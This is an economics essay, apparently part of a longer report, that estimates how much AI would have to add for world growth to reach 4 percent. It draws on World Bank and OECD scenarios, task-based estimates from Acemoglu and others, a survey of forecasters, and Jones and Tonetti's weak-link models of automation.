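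They argue that people who say AI will transform society bear a heavy burden of proof, and must show that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history works in much the same way over long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. This is a good objection to Hanson's and Roodman's dates. It has less force against Davidson's argument about restarting the loop, which needs machines that can do people's work but not a law of history or a settled definition of intelligence. A forecast of 2 percent growth for the rest of the century also extends a curve, and its supporters need to explain why the causes of that growth will last.

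### What the history implies for four percent

The long record shows that growth regimes can change. By Hanson's estimates, the world economy now grows thousands of times faster than it did under hunting, and people living before either great transition would have had little reason to expect it. It is therefore overconfident to rule out a higher growth rate just because it would be new. But we can't predict from the record whether the growth regime will change again, or when.

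The long history of accelerating growth is even less useful for predicting sustained growth of 4 percent, because in neither model does growth rise by one percentage point and stay there. On Roodman's curve, growth passes 4 percent soon after 2000 and 30 percent in the early 2040s, without settling at any rate in between. In Hanson's illustration of a new growth mode, growth is barely above normal in the first year the change is noticeable. It would pass 4 percent within another year or two and keep rising until output doubled every few weeks.

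The ancient data are also too imprecise to show a change that small, since the population estimates for the year 1 may be off by 75 percent. The transitions in Hanson's model, by contrast, raised the growth rate more than a hundredfold. Davidson treats both a rise to 4 percent and a slowdown as part of the ordinary forecast, and applies the lessons of the long history only to growth of 30 percent. He also considers stagnation plausible, because slower population growth would eventually mean fewer new researchers.

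## How much AI would have to add, and what studies and forecasters expect

A more direct approach than extending old trends is to calculate how far today's growth rate falls short of four percent and compare that gap with what economists expect AI to add.

### The size of the gap

The size of the gap depends on the starting point.

| Starting point | Weights | World growth | Needed to reach 4 percent |
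|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, potential growth in the 2020s | GDP | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| World Bank, forecast for 2028 | Market | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| OECD, forecast for 2028 | PPP | 3.3 | 0.7 |

Potential growth is the most natural baseline for a lasting change, and the Bank's estimate assumes no major technological shift, so whatever AI adds comes on top. But the 2.2 percent may be too low. The forecasts for 2028, by contrast, already include some of AI's contribution, mainly through investment. If that investment fell, growth would be lower and the gap wider.

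AI would therefore have to add somewhere between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of the whole world economy.

### The World Bank's three scenarios

Economists at the World Bank have calculated how much AI could raise potential growth between 2026 and 2039. They add an assumed AI effect to TFP growth and leave the other sources of growth unchanged, so by the growth-accounting identity each extra percentage point of TFP growth adds one point to output growth. The table's last column adds each increase to the 2.2 percent baseline.

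| Scenario | Increase in TFP growth | World TFP growth | World potential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | – | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Midpoint of published estimates | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Optimistic estimates | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Transformative | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

Only the transformative scenario exceeds 4 percent, by a tenth of a point. These sums agree with the World Bank's description of its chart for the 2030s, in which transformative AI lifts growth above the 3.6 percent of the 2000s, while the 0.6-point increase leaves it below. Albert, Selcuk and colleagues (2026) write in the Bank's bulletin *Global Monthly* that a one-point increase would come closer to fully reversing the slowdown. The sums may be slightly too high for the 2030s because they keep the contributions of the workforce and the capital stock to growth at current levels.

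The Bank's transformative scenario assumes that AI would raise productivity growth worldwide to the strongest ten-year rate in the historical record across economies and keep it there for 14 years. World TFP growth would have to more than triple.

The Bank's method leaves out one effect that would make 4 percent easier to reach. When productivity rises, new machines and buildings earn more, so companies invest more. In the long run capital tends to grow about as fast as output. If the capital share is one-third and g is the extra output growth, then:

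> g = extra TFP growth + ⅓ × g
>
> g = 1.5 × extra TFP growth

With this extra investment, the 0.6-point scenario would eventually bring world growth to 3.1 percent, the one-point scenario to 3.7 and the transformative scenario to about 5. The TFP gain needed to close the 1.8-point gap would fall to 1.2 points. But capital takes years to catch up, and the extra investment requires more saving.

The Bank calls its scenarios upper bounds because they assume that rich and poor countries gain equally. Advanced economies make up a little under 60 percent of world output at market exchange rates. If they alone achieved the transformative gain, world growth would rise by about 1.1 percentage points, to 3.3 percent, or to about 3.8 percent with the extra investment. If emerging and developing economies gained half as much as the advanced ones, world growth would be about 3.7 percent without the extra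 investment and 4.4 percent with it.

There are good reasons to expect unequal gains across countries. About 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies involve tasks that AI could affect, compared with 40 percent in emerging and developing economies and 26 percent in the poorest countries. The few studies of developing economies mostly find much smaller productivity gains. But middle-income countries already account for 40 percent of ChatGPT use. The poorest countries account for less than 1 percent, but they produce so little that their slow adoption would barely affect world output.

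### If the United States had to do it alone

Much of the debate about AI and growth concerns the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are. The American economy is too small for its growth alone to raise world growth to 4 percent, so a forecast of American growth can't substitute for one of world growth.

Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) puts American GDP at about $32 trillion this year. That is roughly 26 percent of world output at market exchange rates and about 15 percent at purchasing power parity. The OECD forecasts American growth of 2.5 percent for 2026, according to 中财网's *AI投资强劲支撑 OECD上调2026全球增长预测* (2026). The extra American growth needed to close the gap in world growth equals that gap divided by the American share of world output.

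| | PPP weights | Market weights |
|---|---|---|
| World growth forecast for 2026 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Gap to 4 percent | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| American share of world output | 15% | 26% |
| Extra American growth needed | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Total American growth needed | 7.8 | 8.3 |

The United States would have to grow by about 8 percent a year whether world growth is measured at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP). The US share of the world economy is larger at market rates, but world growth measured that way also starts from a lower level. Combining the market-rate share with the OECD's 3.2 percent, which uses PPP weights, would wrongly give only 5.6 percent.

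An American boom on this scale would increase imports and so raise growth in other countries, as demand for AI hardware already does in South Korea. The United States would then need to grow less quickly, but probably still faster than any rate it has sustained in recent decades.

### Building an estimate from tasks

Most estimates of AI's effect on productivity start from individual tasks, such as answering a customer's question or drafting a contract. If AI makes a task cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with fewer resources and use the rest for something else. A result known as Hulten's theorem gives the size of the gain when the savings are small:

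> TFP gain = share of GDP that comes from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of GDP and AI cuts its cost by a quarter. The economy then gets the same bookkeeping for 1.5 percent of GDP and can use the other 0.5 percent elsewhere, so TFP rises by 0.5 percent.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the formula to the whole American economy. Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated each part in turn:

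- AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of tasks.
- AI reduces the labour cost of a task by about 27 percent. Labour is only a little over half of total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4 percent.
- Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 points a year.

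Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year figure to about 0.5 percent, arguing that the easiest tasks come first and AI will save less on harder ones.

Such an estimate describes a level effect. Once every bookkeeper uses the software, bookkeeping stays cheaper but does not keep getting cheaper, and growth returns to its old rate. Dividing the total by ten gives an annual figure that looks like a growth rate but applies only while the technology spreads. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect to that of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth until everybody had one. It contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, which prompted further inventions in many industries, and the microscope, which made research itself more productive. If AI resembles the dynamo or the microscope, its effect on growth could last much longer.

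The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses Acemoglu's framework in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) but assumes that AI affects a wider range of occupations, and more strongly. It projects that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. As the level effect fades, AI's contribution to annual growth falls from about 0.15 percentage points in the first decade to about 0.05 over the following forty years.

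A level effect could still keep growth above 4 percent for five years if it were large and arrived quickly. Once investment has responded, closing the 1.8-point gap takes 1.2 points of extra TFP growth a year, or about 13 percent over ten years. By the formula, AI would provide that gain if, for example, it cut costs by a quarter across half of the world economy. Closing the 0.7-point gap would take a TFP gain of about 5 percent over ten years, which AI would provide by cutting costs by a quarter across one-fifth of the economy.

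These figures are rough, because Hulten's theorem is least reliable when the savings are large. As AI makes some tasks much cheaper, they become a smaller part of total spending, and further savings on them matter less. Essential tasks that improve slowly, known as weak links, then hold back growth.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of AI's effect differ by a factor of more than ten. Some are for the effect on total factor productivity (TFP), and others are for the effect on labour productivity, or output per hour worked. The effect on labour productivity is usually about 1.5 times as large because it includes the gains from extra investment.

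| Source | Points added to growth each year | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | TFP, United States |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 to 2035 | GDP, United States |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | TFP |
| OECD, December 2026 | 0.2–0.6 | Productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 0.07–1.24 | Productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel, from history | 0.8–1.3 | Productivity |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity, G7 countries with high exposure to AI |

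Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula as Acemoglu but got a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his. They read the evidence on each input differently, assuming in particular that companies will find it profitable to use AI for many more tasks. The formula multiplies its inputs, so if AI affects twice as many tasks, companies adopt it for twice the share of those tasks, and the saving on each is twice as large, the estimate is eight times as large.

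Their higher range, 0.8 to 1.3 points, is based on history rather than tasks. It assumes that AI will raise productivity about as much as computers did in the United States or electrification did in Europe. The World Bank uses the same two episodes, and its figures of 0.5 and 0.9 points are lower only because it converts them from labour productivity to TFP. The comparison is reasonable for a technology with so many uses, but it assumes that AI is as important as electricity, which is the main question. Computers and electrification may also have sustained an existing trend instead of adding to it.

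Estimates from OECD researchers fall in between. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) combines the gains from individual tasks with estimates of how exposed each industry is to AI and how quickly firms will adopt it. It also allows for spending to shift towards industries that AI helps less. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the G7. According to Conversable Economist, its top estimate is that AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if it becomes more capable and spreads as fast as mobile phones did, while slow adoption would add only 0.2 to 0.4 points. G7 labour productivity grew by 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, so the top estimate would roughly triple that rate.

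In December 2026, the OECD estimated that AI would add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to growth. This is almost the same as its 2024 estimate, although AI has improved enormously since then. The estimate has probably changed little because the OECD starts from current levels of adoption. Xinhua reports that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI every day at work, and that most firms with AI have not yet reorganised their work around it. Even the 0.6-point estimate depends on wider and more intensive use of AI.

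Some of the assumptions behind the lower estimates are now out of date. Acemoglu's measure of which tasks AI could affect comes from ratings of what language models could do in early 2023. The estimate that companies could profitably automate 23 percent of those tasks comes from a study of computer vision, not language models, and the cost savings come from experiments with early chatbots and writing assistants. Those experiments did not test the long programming and research tasks that AI systems now carry out with little help. The view that AI will struggle with complex tasks has also held up badly in fields such as mathematics and software, where people can check the answers.

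Better AI is not enough reason to change the studies' assumptions about adoption, because companies still need time to change how they work, and much of the economy consists of physical work and personal care. The World Bank notes that, after allowing for adoption, the studies' estimates of how many American tasks AI will make more productive range from 5 to 15 percent. Even at 15 percent, AI would have to cut the cost of those tasks by about a third to raise TFP by 5 percent, the increase needed to close the smallest gap.

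Recent surveys suggest that workers are adopting AI faster than the cautious studies assumed. Human Progress' *AI Use Reaches a Majority of Workers in Europe* reports that 52 percent of surveyed European workers used AI on the job in 2026, up from 26 percent in 2024. About 49 percent use it and save time, and the median user saves 7.7 percent of working hours. Multiplying these figures gives a saving of about 3.8 percent of all working time. If labour is 60 percent of costs, that is worth about 2.3 percent of GDP, more than three times Acemoglu's ten-year estimate.

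This calculation probably overstates what has happened so far. People may misjudge how much time they save, and they may spend it on longer breaks or work of little value. The median user may also be unrepresentative, since a few people report very large savings. But if even a third of the time people report saving turns into extra output, AI has already produced about the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years.

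A broader objection is that the formula leaves out research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside its most important channels. If AI made research faster, the essay argues, productivity growth could double even without more dramatic changes. The task-based figures are therefore best read as estimates of AI's effect on existing work, not as a ceiling on its total effect.

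### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. All the growth forecasts are for the United States.

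The respondents gave forecasts for three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all programming jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
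- With rapid progress, AI matches or surpasses the best people at most mental work. It completes years of research in days, weeks or months, and robots do household and factory work better than most people.

The scenarios describe what AI can do but don't specify how widely people use it. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a professional. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent probability, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

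The table gives each group's median forecast of average annual growth over five years. In the "expected" columns, respondents took all possibilities into account.

| | 2025–29, expected | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, expected | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

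The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth for 2025 to 2029 is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which are around 2 percent. But it is barely above recent American growth. Karger and colleagues summarise the experts' view as growth of around 4 percent by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. That would match the American average from 1951 to 1973, when the population was growing much faster. No group's median forecast was close to 30 percent.

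The economists' explanations mostly concern the economy rather than the technology. They expect businesses to adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity and computers, and they expect ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips to offset some of the gains. They also predict that, with rapid AI progress, the share of American adults in the labour force will fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. That decline helps explain why they expect output per hour to grow by 4.0 percent a year in the late 2040s, but total output by only 3.5 percent.

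The uncertainty around the medians is large. The typical economist's 80 percent range for growth in 2045 to 2049 under rapid progress was 1 to 7 percent, and the typical AI expert's was 2.3 to 9.3 percent. Even for the years to 2030, a quarter of the economists expected rapid progress to bring growth of 4.5 percent or more.

Karger and colleagues also divided up the uncertainty in the economists' forecasts, to see whether it came from AI or from economics. For growth up to 2030, the results were:

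| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI ability | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI ability | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which level AI will reach | 0.3% |

These economists disagree far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive, so knowing how capable AI will be would settle very little of their disagreement. The economist Tom Cunningham argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

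The 0.3 percent is less surprising given how little the economists' probabilities could affect their forecasts. Half of them gave rapid progress a probability between about 7 and 20 percent, and they expected it to add only around one point to growth. Moving from 7 to 20 percent therefore changes an economist's overall forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. The result would probably be different among people who expect rapid progress to bring growth of 20 percent. Karger and colleagues add that two economists may have imagined different AI abilities under the same label, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI.

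The survey has weaknesses too. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. When Karger and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups to correct for this, the economists' growth forecast for 2045 to 2049 under rapid progress fell from 4.0 to 3.5 percent, a change about as large as many of the differences between groups. The survey also showed respondents charts of past growth, which may have drawn their answers towards the historical average.

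AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed. By December 2026, four years before the rapid scenario's date, it has some of the abilities the scenario describes, especially in research. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Other abilities remain far off, such as robots that can repair the plumbing in any home. The economists' 14 percent now looks low for the mental work in the scenario, though less so for the scenario as a whole.

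The economists might not forecast much higher growth if they were asked again now. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of a separate panel from February 2026. That panel thought rapid AI progress was more likely, but its economic forecasts were nearly the same. This fits the finding that economists' growth forecasts depend mostly on how they think the economy absorbs new technology.

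The World Bank's transformative scenario requires world TFP to grow by 2.7 percent a year, starting now. That is faster than most of the surveyed economists expect for the United States under rapid progress, in which machines surpass people at most work. Their median forecast in that case is 2.0 percent a year up to 2030 and 2.5 percent in the late 2040s. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, puts American TFP growth after the Second World War at around 2 percent a year.

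Faster growth in the United States alone would raise world growth only a little. If the United States grew by 3.5 percent a year instead of 2.5, world growth would rise by about 0.15 points with PPP weights and 0.26 points at market rates. Even US growth of 5.3 percent, the AI experts' figure, would add only 0.4 points with PPP weights and 0.7 at market rates. But if growth rose by one point in every country, the forecasts of world growth for 2028 would rise to 4.3 percent with PPP weights and 3.8 percent at market rates.

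## Why tasks that AI cannot do limit growth

Once AI makes some kinds of work almost free, total output depends mostly on the essential tasks that are still improving slowly. Aghion, Jones and Jones included such bottlenecks in a 2019 model of AI and growth.

Weak links are one of the main reasons many economists expect even very capable AI to raise growth slowly. They are a better argument against growth of 30 percent than against growth of 4 percent.

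### How weak links work

The standard example of how one failed part can ruin the whole is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a few rubber seals failed in the cold. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the same idea to business. Selling a phone takes design, manufacturing, marketing, retail and customer service, and a company that fails at one of these loses much of the value of the others.

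Tasks that AI cannot do also matter within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists than before, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, so automating it can make the remaining parts more valuable. Jones expects wages to fall in jobs where AI takes over every task, such as driving for Uber.

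How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, s, which measures how far people switch towards a task when it gets cheaper. If s is 0.5, a 10 percent fall in a task's relative price raises its relative use by only about 5 percent, so spending on it falls. If s is 1, use rises just enough to keep spending the same. When s is below 1, production requires some of every task.

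The model needs only two groups of tasks. Let A be the output of the tasks that AI improves and B the output of all the others, both measured relative to today, so that each starts at 1. Let c be the first group's share of total costs today. Total output, again relative to today, is:

> Y = [c × A^((s−1)/s) + (1 − c) × B^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

When s is 0.5, the exponents all become −1 and the formula is much simpler:

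> 1/Y = c/A + (1 − c)/B

Suppose a company spends half its budget on writing software and half on installing equipment, and AI improves only the software.

| Software output | Total output | Software's share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

Doubling the software raises total output by a third. But no amount of software can more than double output, because the company still installs the same amount of equipment.

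### The Baumol effect

The falling cost share in the table is an example of the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. As software gets cheaper, the company spends a smaller share of its budget on it and a larger share on installation, which isn't improving. Total growth is the average of the tasks' growth rates, weighted by their shares of cost, so the fast-improving task counts for less and less.

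If software output grows by 10 percent a year and installation by 1 percent, the company's total output grows by 5.5 percent at first. After 27 years, software makes up only 9 percent of costs and total growth has fallen to 1.8 percent, even though software output is still growing by 10 percent a year.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that a computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and other information technology is about 3.0 percent, down from a peak of 4.3 percent around 2000. People use far more computing power, but its price has fallen faster than its use has grown.

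By contrast, the share of income going to all machines and buildings rose from 35 percent in 1950 to 42 percent in 2023. Companies kept finding new tasks to automate, and each one moved from the slowly improving group to the fast-improving one. Whether AI raises growth for long therefore depends more on how many new tasks it can take over than on how good it becomes at the tasks it already does.

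### What unlimited cognitive work would add

To find the most that AI could add by improving a fixed set of tasks, let A grow without limit. Because s is below one, the exponent on A is negative, and the term containing A shrinks to zero. If the other tasks stay as they are, B is still 1, which leaves:

> Y = (1/(1 − c))^(s/(1−s))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. When s is 0.5, the exponent is 1. Unlimited free software would then make the economy 1/0.98 times as large, a one-time gain of about 2 percent.

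Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Workers receive about two-thirds of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume half of this pays for cognitive work, so c is one-third.

| s | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work | The cognitive gain per year, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 1.0 points |
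| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 1.8 points |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 4.1 points |
| 0.7 | 5% | 158% | 9.9 points |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an s of 0.3. They report the gain from cognitive work as 18 percent, but their formula gives 19. This gain is a level effect, so if AI took ten years to deliver it, growth would be about 1.8 percentage points higher for those ten years and then return to its old rate.

World growth is only 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points short of 4 percent. If the whole world achieved the 19 percent gain from unlimited cognitive work within ten years, that would just about close even the widest gap, though it would be far from explosive growth. The world would probably gain less than the United States, because poorer countries have fewer jobs that AI could affect.

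AI could have most of this effect without being close to infinitely productive. With s at 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive work would raise total output by 14 percent, and a tenfold increase would raise it by almost the full 19 percent. Because of weak links, early improvements produce most of the gain and later ones add very little.

The formula also leaves out what the displaced workers do next. It holds the output of all other tasks fixed, even though half of the country's labour, measured by pay, would be free to do other work. This is why it gives less than 1 percent for software when s is 0.3, whereas Hulten's theorem would give 2 percent for removing a 2 percent cost.

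Suppose instead that all the displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, doubling the labour on those tasks. Even with no more machines than today, total output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19, which is equivalent to 4 percentage points of growth a year for ten years. The actual gain would be smaller, because many displaced workers would be less good at their new jobs, such as accountants who became electricians, and some would stop working altogether. But even a partial move would greatly affect whether growth passed 4 percent.

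Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that people often use AI as a partner, and asks what would happen if people and machines did the bottleneck tasks together. An electrician might find faults faster with AI, for example, even if no robot can rewire a house. Such help would be especially valuable in a weak-link economy because, once cognitive work is practically unlimited, total output rises in proportion to the output of the remaining tasks. Making those tasks 10 percent more productive would then make the whole economy 10 percent larger.

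Jones did a similar calculation for the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Conversable Economist reports that in this version cognitive labour makes up 50 percent of the economy's inputs, and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19 percent. The gain matches the earlier one only by coincidence. The formula gives 19 percent when s is about 0.2, so Jones's article assumes that AI takes over more of the economy than in the earlier calculation, but that the remaining tasks are harder to replace.

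### How easily one task can replace another

No one has measured s directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily companies substitute capital for labour. A review of many such studies finds an average elasticity of 0.3, while two more recent papers estimate 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on s. When wages rise, companies use more of the machines they have and also hand new tasks over to machines, which makes capital and labour appear more interchangeable than the tasks are. This reasoning is sound, but it does not show how far below these limits s lies, and the recent papers do not rule out a value of 0.5.

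The assumed elasticity of substitution between cognitive and other work has also fallen, from 0.5 in the January slides to 0.3 in the March paper and, according to the blog Bayesian Investor, to 0.2 by July. If cognitive work is a third of the economy, making it unlimited would raise output by 50 percent at the first value, 19 percent at the second and 11 percent at the third.

The shrinking income share of computers supports an elasticity below one, but doesn't show how far below. Past elasticities also reflect how companies responded to ordinary changes in wages and prices. We know much less about how they would reorganise if cognitive work cost almost nothing. For example, a builder who can't hire enough electricians might use AI to design houses that need less wiring on site, and such changes take time to show up in data.

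The exact value of s matters far more for whether growth passes 4 percent than for whether it becomes explosive. Output can't become infinite at any value of s below one, as long as people still have to do some of the tasks. But making all cognitive work unlimited over ten years would raise annual growth by about one percentage point if s is 0.2, and by about four if it is 0.5.

### How much past growth came from automation

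Jones and Tonetti also use the model to measure how much automation contributed to American growth. They need to know which tasks machines took over and when, but no statistical agency collects that information. They considered hiring research assistants to search the historical literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead.

They first asked it for a long list of essential tasks in each industry, such as engine assembly in car making. Each task had to exist both in 1950 and today, and people had to be able to do it in principle. They then asked what fraction of each task the industry had automated by each of several dates, roughly ten years apart, and averaged the answers for each date. For American private business, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 percent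 of the tasks that people were still doing each year.

They also assume that companies tend to automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while things people find easy, such as walking, are hard for machines.

A company switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better and the worker mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti write TFP growth as:

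> TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)
>
> 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

The baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that affects productivity, such as how well the economy allocates its resources, was about zero. Practically all American TFP growth since 1950 therefore came from machines. On average, machines improved at the tasks they had taken over by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people improved at the remaining tasks. The baseline leaves out gains from better education, because the official figures already remove them. Jones and Tonetti suspect that today's graduates are not much better than those of 1950 at writing essays without a computer.

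They then calculate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while the machines they already used kept improving. Machines would have become superb at a third of the tasks, and the Baumol effect would have cut their share of income almost to zero.

| Share of TFP growth lost if automation had stopped | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
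|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, stopped in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture, stopped in 1950 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Motor vehicles, stopped in 1987 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Software, stopped in 1987 | 25% | 50% | 95% |
| Computers, stopped in 1987 | 14% | 20% | 30% |

A loss of more than 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The exercise assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly even if nobody could use them for anything new, which is unlikely.

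The biggest weakness is how the study dates automation. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and an earlier version described the use of ChatGPT as the weak link in their results. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the finding that machines drove nearly all growth no longer holds. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to find its margin of error. Until then, the 87 percent figure is best read as an illustration of how much automation could have mattered.

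The same accounting shows roughly how much faster automation would have to be for world growth to reach 4 percent. If capital's share of income, s, is stable, output per worker grows by about the baseline plus the automation rate divided by 1 − s. With the American figures, that is −0.1 + 1.7/0.7, or 2.3 percent a year. Each additional 0.7 points of automation adds about one point to growth. To close a gap of 0.7 to 1.8 points, machines would have to take over 2.2 to 3.0 percent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7 percent.

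Jones and Tonetti estimate that between 1987 and 2017 the American car industry automated 2.4 percent of its remaining tasks a year, the software industry 3.2 percent and the computer industry 4.2 percent. To sustain growth above four percent, the world economy as a whole would have to automate at a pace that only some industries have managed, but it would not have to match the computer industry.

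### Two simulations of the future

In the last part of their paper, Jones and Tonetti run their model forward to simulate two versions of the American economy. In the model, new ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

In the first, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. With the model's assumed population growth of 1 percent a year, total output would be growing by about 3.5 percent a year in 2075. If AI only continues this pattern, it won't bring growth of 4 percent, even in the United States.

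In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones presented somewhat higher figures in May under the heading "Moore's Law everywhere", a reference to the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

| Growth in income per person, machines improving as in computers | At the start | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March version | 4.2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
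| May version | 4.7% | 7.3% | 13.0% |

In the March version, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. The simulation shows what would happen if tractors, cranes and hospital equipment improved as quickly as computer chips. Its dates are not a forecast, because it begins around 2020 with growth at twice the actual rate.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect an outcome between them. Four percent growth would also fall between them, requiring much more than a continuation of past automation but a good deal less than computer-like progress everywhere.

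Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which people must always do 3 percent of tasks. Growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which they put at 0.5 percent a year, but in the simulation in which past patterns continue, this makes no visible difference for 75 years. In a separate example, AI becomes infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks and never learns to do the other 5 percent. With s at 0.3, output still rises to 3.6 times its starting level. If that took 30 years, it would add more than four points a year to growth. Growth could therefore stay above 4 percent for decades even if AI never learns to do some tasks.

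Coey, writing about the January version, objects that research in the model improves machines for all tasks at once. In practice, companies have a strong incentive to aim research at the bottlenecks, where improvements pay most. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this with a model in which machines learn from data. When tasks in that model are hard to substitute for one another, investment goes to the tasks with the least data, and automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect.

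But companies had the same incentive in the past, and the 1.7 percent automation rate already reflects 70 years of inventors trying to replace the most expensive labour. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove than they used to be, not just more profitable.

Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number grows with investment, because the slow increase in human labour is the main limit on growth in the model. The model partly allows for this already. If AI can do a task, it counts as capital, and companies can buy as much of it as they can afford. A separate category of digital workers would raise growth only if they could do a wider range of tasks than earlier machines, or became cheaper faster. They may well do both, but then the model's parameter values would need to change more than its structure.

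The most serious objection is that the numbers come from the years before modern AI. The data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry. Coey argues that the last few years have brought important new information and that AI may change some of the quantities held fixed in the model, including how easily researchers build on earlier work. The simulation based on computers partly addresses this by allowing a sharp break with the past, but its faster pace comes from the history of one industry, not from any measurement of what AI is doing now.

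### Whether the remaining tasks will stay human

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth. It bases this mainly on robots, arguing that AI can now learn general skills instead of one task at a time, that software is no longer the chief obstacle to useful robots, and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

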